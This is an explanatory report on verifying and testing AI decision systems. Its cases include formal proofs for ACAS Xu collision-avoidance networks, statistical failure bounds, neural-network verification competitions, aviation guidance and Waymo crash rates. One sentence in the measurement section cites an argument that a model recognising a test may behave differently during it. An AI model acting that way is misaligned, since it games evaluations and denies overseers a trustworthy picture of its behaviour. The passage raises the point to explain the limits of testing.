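# Whether AI decision systems can be shown to be reliable, transparent and provably correct: evidence from nine cases

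## What it means for a decision system to be reliable, transparent or provable

A decision system is software whose output people or machines act on, either directly or after someone has reviewed it. Such systems steer cars, read photographs of the retina, score loan applicants or renew prescriptions. Many contain a trained model, which is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers by running the formula on examples, measuring the error in the outputs and changing the numbers slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows. In a neural network, a very common kind of model, the formula consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A person can see every weight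 in a large network and still not know why it classified one retina as healthy and another as diseased.

Buyers, regulators and people affected by AI decision systems ask for assurances about them, but often confuse three separate claims: that a system is reliable, that it is transparent, and that it can be proved correct.

### Three properties that come apart

A system is reliable if it fails no more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, adopts an international standard's definition, under which a reliable item performs as required for a given time and "under given conditions". A figure such as "99.9% accurate" is therefore not a claim about reliability unless the cases and setting it covers are specified.

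A system is transparent if a named party can inspect it and see how it works, how well it performs or why it decided a particular case. It is provable if a mathematical proof shows, from stated assumptions, that it has a stated property.

A decision system can be reliable, transparent or provable without having the other two properties. A neural network that misreads one handwritten postcode in fifty thousand would be reliable enough for the post office that uses it, even if its makers kept the weights secret and nobody had proved anything about it. A clinic might send home every patient who scores under five points on a printed checklist. Anyone can follow that system from start to finish, but if the checklist's author guessed the points, it may still miss half the serious cases, and there is nothing to prove because nobody has stated what a correct result would be. A sealed heating controller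 might come with a sound proof that it never sets the boiler above 70 degrees, yet leave the house cold every other morning and give the owner no way to find out why.

NIST similarly says that transparency does not guarantee accuracy, but that it is harder for outsiders to tell whether an opaque system is accurate.

### What a proof rests on

Formal verification means proving by computer that a system meets its specification for every input in a given range. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs a verification tool needs: a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to check. The tool then reports whether the property holds. If it does not, the tool usually provides a counterexample, which is a specific input or sequence of events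 that violates the specification.

In an invented example, the model of the system describes a warehouse cart that travels at 2 metres per second. Its brakes engage 0.1 seconds after its sensor detects a person, and then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The specification requires the sensor to stay at least 1 metre from any person. The assumptions about the world are that people stand still, the floor is dry and the sensor detects everyone at 2.5 metres. Under these assumptions, the cart rolls 0.2 metres before the brakes engage and another 1.0 metre while braking, so it stops 1.3 metres from the person. This proves that the specification holds. If the sensor range were only 2 metres, the specification would fail. A person first detected at 2 metres would be a counterexample, because the cart would stop 0.8 metres away.

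Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic, and the cart can still hit someone:

| What is wrong | In the warehouse | Where the cart really stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the system | Worn brakes engage after 0.4 seconds | 0.7 metres from the person |
| Specification | It measures from the sensor, but the bumper sticks out half a metre | Bumper 0.8 metres from the person |
| Assumption about the world | A wet floor halves the braking | 0.3 metres from the person |

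Specifications often contain errors or gaps, even in software that experts wrote with verification in mind. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 formally specified software projects, reports an audit of its specifications that confirmed 38 defects across nine projects. No program could satisfy some of the faulty specifications. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software and checked it with a prover, which proved all 49,280 required statements. In one component, the agent's code swapped two fields when deriving an encryption key. The proofs for that component covered run-time errors such as overflow, but nobody had specified the order of the fields, so the mistake surfaced only when the program tried to communicate with an independent implementation and the first encrypted message failed.

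An error in the model of the system is harder to spot, because the model usually looks just like the system. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a proof about a neural network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the same network runs in the rounded arithmetic of a real computer. Proofs about ordinary programs have a similar weakness, because they assume that the underlying software is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a test in which an AI agent attacked a file-compression program that other agents had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. After 105 million automated trials, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it had found one bug in a file-reading module about which nothing had been proved and another in the Lean runtime,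 which every Lean proof assumes to be correct. This is good evidence for proof as a method, and a fair illustration of how the remaining failures tend to occur in code that was never proved or was assumed to be correct.

A proof about a system always depends on some assumptions about the world. It relates the system to a model, and only other kinds of evidence can show that the model matches the world. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with an unusually thorough proof. Its developers' list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, includes hardware that works to specification and stays within its operating conditions. The developers note that a cosmic ray flipping a bit of memory is enough to void the proof's predictions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on commitments that bind AI agents, gives a more everyday example, in which the record shows a payment within budget but omits extra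 fees that the service charged.

The difficulty is greater for AI because two of the three inputs, the environment and the specification, may be impossible to write down in full. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter to a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone all the ways they might behave. They also ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects, and suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. They propose that the system check its assumptions about the environment as it runs. Engineers often pair such a check with a runtime safeguard, a simpler component that overrides the AI when there is a problem.

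### What measurement can establish

When nobody can prove a system correct, evaluators can count its errors instead. Suppose a screening system examines 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. It flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 90%. It also flags 45 of the 900 healthy people, so its false positive rate is 5% and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, is 95%. The false positive rate is a share of healthy people, which differs from the share of alarms that are false. Here 45 of the 135 alarms are false, or a third, and that share would be higher if the disease were rarer.

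These figures come from a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different ones. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. For 90 cases caught out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 82% to 95%. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

Safety claims often rest on tests that found no failures. If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with confidence 1 − α, the tester needs that chance to be no more than α, which might be 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives the number of failure-free trials needed, n = ln α / ln(1 − p), which is about ln(1/α)/p for small p.

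To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 trials, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. This figure comes from dividing the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, which is about 3, by the target failure rate of 0.001. The exact formula gives 2,995. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would still pass this test about 5% of the time, which is the risk of error the tester has accepted. A single failure means the system has not passed, so a tester who wants to allow for one has to plan for about 4,700 trials from the start.

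Conversely, by the same formula, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and apply it when a trial has found no case of a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Small samples therefore prove very little. By the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, the true rate of adverse events could still be as high as 14% after twenty patients without one. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) calculates that a bound of one failure in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. It also shows that a partial proof can reduce this number. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, the tester need only sample the remaining thousandth,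 and three million runs are enough.

The bound depends on conditions that a count of clean trials cannot confirm. The trials must be independent. Three thousand video frames from ten minutes on one street are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever makes the system fail in one frame is likely to be present or absent in all of them. The test cases must also resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Ray and Thakkar assume that the tester knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs in use, which is seldom true outside a benchmark. The old bound no longer applies when the mix of cases changes (distribution shift), as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a taxi service moves to a snowier city. External validation, which tests the finished system on data from places that had no part in building it, is therefore stronger evidence than a good score on data from the places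 that built it. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that recent AI raises a further problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and then even a huge number of clean trials is evidence only about behaviour under test.

The system must also stay the same, because the 3,000 trials tested only one version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications run on another company's language model, which can change without the application's owner being consulted or even notified. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives similar bounds for AI agents on multi-step tasks, warns against reading them as unconditional safety claims, because audits do not test the underlying assumptions.

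### A proposed certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using sampling to license AI systems. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require risk to be acceptable without giving a number. Under their scheme, a public authority first sets the highest failure probability it will tolerate and the range of input disturbances over which the system's answers must remain stable. They regard this choice as a value judgment and compare it to setting a speed limit.

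To test an emergency-braking camera, for example, the developer then draws a sample of pedestrian images that the network already classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies of each, with glare, scratches or sensor noise. The developer records the network's confidence in its leading wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, either as they stand or after a standard transformation, the developer can use the tail of the curve to calculate the probability that the network will choose the wrong answer. The developer averages that probability over the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the authority's limit. The developer can run the whole test by querying the network, without looking inside it.

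The bell curve assumption lets the method estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but it is also the method's main weakness. When the scores do not fit the curve, the formal guarantee no longer holds, and Levy and Perl report that this happens often when the method tests language models on text with random typing errors. They mention conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set that contains the right one at a chosen rate, as a possible way to avoid the assumption. They also cite a comparison on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. This result is encouraging for moderate failure rates but is little help with the limit in their braking example, which is borrowed from aviation and allows one failure in a billion per operating hour. The inequality they use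 for the sampling margin would require roughly two billion billion images to reach a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The braking example is only an illustration, and they give no measurements from a real vehicle.

Even a certificate with a more modest limit would cover less than its name suggests, because it concerns only random, bounded disturbances to inputs that the network already gets right. A network that misses one pedestrian in ten on a clear day could pass if it still detects the other nine when the input is disturbed. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, unfamiliar kinds of input, fairness and explanations. They also require a new test after any material update or change in operating conditions, meaning the range of situations for which the authority approved the system. The scheme's strength is that it forces someone to state the tolerable failure rate publicly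 beforehand, so that a later test can show the claim to be false.

### Transparent to whom

The same certificate would help a regulator judge how well the camera performs, but it wouldn't explain to an injured pedestrian why the vehicle failed to brake. Transparency depends on who needs the information. The draft standard *IEEE P7001* defines separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. NIST also wants the information fitted to the recipient's role and knowledge.

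Three of these audiences matter for almost any decision system. When a bank scores loan applications, for example, the regulator needs records of errors and test results broken down by group, and may also need the model itself, which the bank can share in confidence. The loan officer, who operates the system, has little use for the model's weights but needs to know how often the score is wrong and whether the applicant resembles the people on whom the bank tested the system. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned him down and what he could correct or contest.

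A bank can satisfy any one of them without informing the others. If it uses an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, it can take the reasons it gives an applicant directly from that calculation. With a large neural network, it has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, and the applicant cannot check whether that explanation matches what the network computed.

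## Proofs about neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers can prove that a neural network has certain properties even when nobody can explain its decisions. One of their most popular test cases is a set of 45 networks designed to keep drones clear of other aircraft. The networks are tiny by modern standards, and engineers know exactly what each one should output because they trained it to copy a table.

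### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its intended successor, ACAS X, has a version for airliners (ACAS Xa) that also gives vertical advisories, and a version for drones (ACAS Xu) that adds horizontal ones.

Most of the decision-making happens before the flight. The designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends, with known probabilities, on the current state and the action taken. A state consists of the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A computer works backwards through the model, scores every advisory in every state and stores the scores in a table. An advisory scores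 lower if it tends to end in a collision or is an unnecessary alert. About once a second during the flight, the system looks up the current state in the table, interpolates between the nearest entries and issues the advisory with the best score.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that the horizontal table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 GB even after thinning by a factor of about 180, and that an aircraft would need at least 4 GB of memory to run it. A current flight management computer has only 512 MB, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017) that 45 networks, totaling less than 3 MB, can replace the table.

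The researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right turns (3 degrees per second). The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

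These networks are research prototypes. Katz and colleagues write that ACAS Xu's development had focused on the table, and that engineers were exploring the networks as a replacement. Nine years later, Christensen and colleagues still call the original implementations table-based. They describe the open-source networks they use as proof-of-concept approximations, which do not cover the full range of the published ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu standards. A flaw in one of the networks is therefore not evidence of a flaw in a certified unit.

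### How Reluplex proves a property

Before Reluplex, engineers had checked the collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulation cannot rule out a bad advisory between the tested points, because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs. The Reluplex algorithm checks a user-specified property over that whole range and either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists.

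The difficulty comes from the function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A unit is active when it receives a positive number, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when it receives a negative number, which it replaces with zero. If it were known which of the 300 units were active, the network would reduce to additions and multiplications by constants, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, could decide whether any input met a given list of linear constraints. Trying every combination of active and inactive units, known as case splitting, would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

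Reluplex postpones the splitting. It treats the number a unit receives and the number it passes on as two separate variables, temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent, and corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden units. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

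1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm sets it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of what the hidden units pass on, so the algorithm makes the unit that receives x pass on 0.5.
3. That unit now passes on 0.5 while receiving 0, which violates the ReLU rule. The algorithm raises the received value to 0.5.
4. The received value must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The other unit then receives −0.5 and correctly passes on 0.

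Every constraint now holds, so the answer is yes, with x = 0.5 as the example. The algorithm never had to split.

Showing that no example exists usually requires splitting the problem into cases. Suppose the same network accepts inputs from −1 to 1, and we want to know whether its output can reach 1.5. If the unit that receives x is active, then x is at least 0, the other unit outputs 0, and the network's output equals x, which is at most 1. If the unit is inactive, then x is at most 0 and the network's output equals −x, again at most 1. The output therefore stays below 1.5 for every input in the range, tested or not.

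On the real networks, Reluplex splits on a unit only after five failed repairs. It also keeps tightening the limits on each unit's input. Once those limits show that a unit must be active or must be inactive, Reluplex no longer has to repair it or split on it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled the rest.

One of the ten properties checked concerns a head-on encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly at the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score. Reluplex found no violation in any of the 42 networks tested, after nearly eight hours of computation and 52,080 splits in total. On average, the longest chain of nested splits involved only 22 of a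 network's 300 units. The check left out three networks, which cover encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

The other properties had mixed results:

- When the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, which took more than four and a half days of computation, and ran out of time on the other four.
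- In the same situation, "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score. This failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The fault therefore lay in the specification.
- With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample where the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it.
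- With a large vertical separation, one network should never advise a strong turn. Reluplex could not settle this, partly because the property covered almost the entire input range.

The remaining six properties, among them the head-on one, held on every network tested.

Reluplex also tested local robustness, or whether small changes to an input leave the advisory unchanged. A network is δ-locally robust at a point x if it gives the same advisory for every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. At one of five test points, Reluplex found a change in advisory for δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none for δ = 0.025. At other points, the network was robust for δ = 0.1.

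A technical weakness of these proofs is that Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic, because exact fractions would have made the calculation far slower. Reluplex checked the accumulated error periodically, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the result without guaranteeing that it is correct.

### Why the problem is hard in general

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly when it exists. Such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems.

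Checking is easy because one only has to run the network on the proposed input. To show that finding an input is hard, the researchers translated a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. In the translation, each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

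y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three terms are 0, then y = 0. If one or more are 1, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1. The network adds up the y values of all n clauses, and the total reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. Extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1. A tool that could quickly determine whether any input makes the output reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

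The result concerns the worst case, and real networks can be much easier to verify. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions about the collision avoidance networks within 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three of them in the four hours allowed.

### Collisions despite the proofs

Satisfying the head-on property does little to show whether the drone would survive. At the speeds the property specifies, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second from meeting. If they are already at the same altitude, a strong turn will move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Every such encounter could therefore end in a crash even if the network satisfied the property. The outcome depends on the system's earlier advisories and on how the aircraft moved in response.

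Engineers call a property of a single output open-loop. A closed-loop property covers the whole cycle in which the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the network receives the new situation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions in this sense. They made several assumptions in the system's favour:

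- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed, and turns at exactly the advised rate.
- The drone follows each advisory immediately.
- The sensors make no errors.

Real equipment would have to cope with much harder conditions, but a system that fails under these cannot be safe in general. The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. "Collision" here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

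Bak and Tran avoided the difficulties of network verification by changing the system slightly. They added a step that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has only a finite number of possible inputs, and the researchers can simply run it on each one. Their search goes backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small groups. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
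2. For each group and each possible advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones where the system really would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat, one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, the group is unreachable. If the search arrives at a state where the aircraft are still out of range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

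If every group is unreachable, the rounded system is safe. If not, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the researchers make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original system.

Finding a collision in the original system took less than a minute. In one case, a slow drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range, and was hit anyway. A longer detection range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into the intruder's way. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's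 bearing passed directly behind the drone, so the number representing it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. This time the proof succeeded, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. It applies only to the system with rounding. Its practical value is also small, because the standards set a maximum ground speed of 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second), as Christensen and colleagues note, and nearly all of the proved range is above that. When Bak and Tran tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original networks, with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

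They also measured how well random testing would have done. They simulated a batch of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal assumptions and repeated this a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or seven collisions in all hundred batches, so at least 93 batches had none. A tester with one of the batches without a collision could correctly have put the collision rate for such encounters below about two in a million, without knowing that any collisions existed. Random testing also missed the collisions involving faster drones. Across 150 million converging encounters, the fastest drone to collide was flying at 343 feet per second.

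Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without it. A system can do very well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as with the drone that turned back.

Bak and Tran examined the networks but not the table used to train them, so it is still unclear whether the table would have prevented the same collisions. Their work also shows that closed-loop proofs are possible. With the drone's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. An earlier method had needed 227 hours of processor time for a simpler system at the same speeds, though it could also account for sensor errors and delayed reactions.

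### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

If the table is the specification, a more direct way to deal with a network's errors is to find them all and store the right answers. A Safety Net, a form of runtime safeguard, does this. Christensen and colleagues, all at the German Aerospace Center, train a network on the whole table and then run it on every entry. Wherever the network disagrees with the table, they save the correct advisory in a separate list. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and issues the stored advisory if that point is on the list. Otherwise, it uses the network's advisory.

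The combined system matches the table at every grid point, however bad the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer. The usual rule that developers must test a model on unseen data does not apply, because every grid point the network receives is in the table.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
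|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement between network and table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit in the memory of current avionics, and each produces an advisory in under a tenth of a millisecond. The researchers compare the total sizes with the 4 GiB that the table-based ACAS X needs, which gives a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system. This comparison is too generous because the 4 GiB table covers many speeds, whereas the simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Its grid has only about 2.2 million points, so a list of the correct advisories, with one byte for each point, would take up about 2 MiB, less than half the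 size of the Safety Net. For the vertical system, the same list would need about 35 MiB. Each stored correction takes up some 200 to 300 bytes, and the researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

The design might still save memory at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues expect around 1.2 billion states per network for ACAS Xu. They have not built a Safety Net of that size, and they warn against treating their figures as estimates for a certified product.

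The guarantee also covers only the grid points. A real aircraft is almost always between them, where the Safety Net uses the advisory for the nearest point and the original system interpolates between several, so the two can disagree. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that moves the intruder almost 1,600 feet to one side, about three times the collision radius. An earlier Safety Net study used a formal verification tool to check agreement over whole regions instead of points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to later work.

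Even if the system agreed perfectly with the table, that would show only that it is as safe as the table. Because a Safety Net rounds its inputs, Bak and Tran's backward search could in principle test whether the net prevents collisions, but Christensen and colleagues report no such analysis.

### What today's tools can settle

Safety Nets built by exhaustive checking don't need a network verification tool, but these tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. Most of the best ones now first calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on each layer's outputs over the permitted range of inputs. If the limits on the network's final output satisfy the property, the proof is finished. If they are too loose to prove it, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, using a graphics processor to handle many cases in parallel.

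An annual competition compares the tools on the same problems and equivalent hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. The problems included 186 cases based on the ten Reluplex properties, which were now applied to more of the networks. Each case had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. Bak and another researcher at Stony Brook University had produced Vibecheck in two months, mainly with an AI coding agent. It came second overall, behind α,β-CROWN.

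Other networks are harder, and size does not explain the differences very well:

| Networks | Question | Most cases settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|
| 45 collision avoidance networks, about 13,000 weights each | The ten Reluplex properties | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier with 138 million weights (VGG-16) | Local robustness | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifier with 3.6 million weights (Tiny ImageNet) | Local robustness | 178 of 200 |
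| Six image classifiers trained to make robustness provable | Local robustness | 38 of 60 |
| Three road-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | Local robustness | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Two vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each | Local robustness | 200 of 200 reported, next best 123 |

α,β-CROWN settled every question about the VGG-16 network, which is over 10,000 times the size of a collision avoidance network. The transformers are far smaller but contain more complicated functions than ReLU. Permitting a larger change to the input also makes verification harder, because it leaves more units undecided.

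Success rates depend on how the organisers and contributors chose the problems. The creator of the 60-case set deliberately included many cases that were difficult for α,β-CROWN. He drew them from a pool of 60,000, and the tool timed out on only 5% of that pool, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case.

The 200 proofs for the transformers call for some caution because ACT, the tool that reported them, gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the creators of this set had removed the images for which they could easily find one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Anyone can easily check a claimed counterexample by running the network, but for now, accepting a claim that none exists means trusting the tool. A long-term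 goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

Nearly all these questions are open-loop, meaning that they concern a single output of the network rather than how the system behaves over time. Two sets of problems cover behavior over time by building a model of the physical system into the network. One set has 12 control problems about whether a system that starts in a safe state always remains in one. The other has 80 cases about the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone. The best tools settled all 92, but the systems have at most six state variables, and how well the proofs apply to real systems depends on the accuracy of the physical models.

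### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in April 2024 on how it expects to approve machine learning in aircraft. Aviation software normally follows a V-shaped process, in which developers work down from requirements to code and then back up through successive tests. EASA's W-shaped version adds steps for managing the training data, verifying the training process, and verifying the trained model both before and after its installation in the final system. According to Christensen and colleagues, the guidance asks developers for three kinds of evidence about the model:

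- a numerical limit on how much worse it may perform on new inputs than on its training data
- tests against each formal requirement
- evidence of stable behaviour throughout the operating conditions, including rare and extreme cases.

The numerical limit is a problem for large networks, and EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net avoids the problem because its developers have checked every grid point, leaving no new inputs and no remaining error. The argument is sound for the grid, but the guidance covers all operating conditions, and an aircraft's position and heading vary continuously. Christensen and colleagues report no EASA ruling on the question. A newer draft of the guidance, still open for consultation when they wrote, extends it from machine learning to AI in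 general and splits the requirement into an estimate before training and a check afterwards. They expect a Safety Net to pass the check, but they concede that the theory is still too weak to provide the estimate for large networks.

The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are jointly preparing a more detailed standard, ED-324, which SAE calls AS6983. Christensen and colleagues describe it as forthcoming. Its working group has developed a framework for assurance cases, structured arguments that link each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Other researchers have already written an assurance case for an ACAS Xu controller with a Safety Net. Its central claim is that the table is the specification, so exact agreement with the table amounts to exhaustive testing.

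In aviation, the evidence a developer needs depends on what could happen if the function failed. There are five levels, from A for failures that could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that systems with machine learning, including one that recognises runway signs, can meet the conventional requirements up to level C, which covers major failures such as those that noticeably add to the crew's workload. They conclude that levels A and B will require methods designed specifically for AI. Researchers have proved the most about collision avoidance networks, but an advisory that turns an aircraft into the path of another could be catastrophic. These networks would therefore perform a more critical function than any machine learning system shown to meet the conventional requirements.

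## The crash record of driverless taxis

The designers of a collision avoidance system can describe an encounter between two aircraft with a handful of numbers. Nobody has a comparable description of a city street, so the main evidence about driverless taxis is their crash rate per mile. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest record. Its taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, but they can request information from a remote employee in unusual situations.

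### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo regularly updates a public comparison of its cars with human drivers. The edition with data through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares crash rates only on surface streets because Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a comparison.

Waymo's own crashes are fairly easy to count. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under an instrument called the Standing General Order. Human drivers often report nothing, so Waymo has to estimate how often they crash:

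1. It takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the one to compare with a taxi fleet.
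3. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
4. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. These tend to be dense areas, where human drivers also crash more.

Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touches one of its cars in traffic, whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The last column uses the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its own crash rates, and assumes no uncertainty in the human figure.

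| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The remaining doubts are about the comparison with human drivers, and the intervals do not account for them. For example, the correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate that may not fit these cities, but its effect is modest. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

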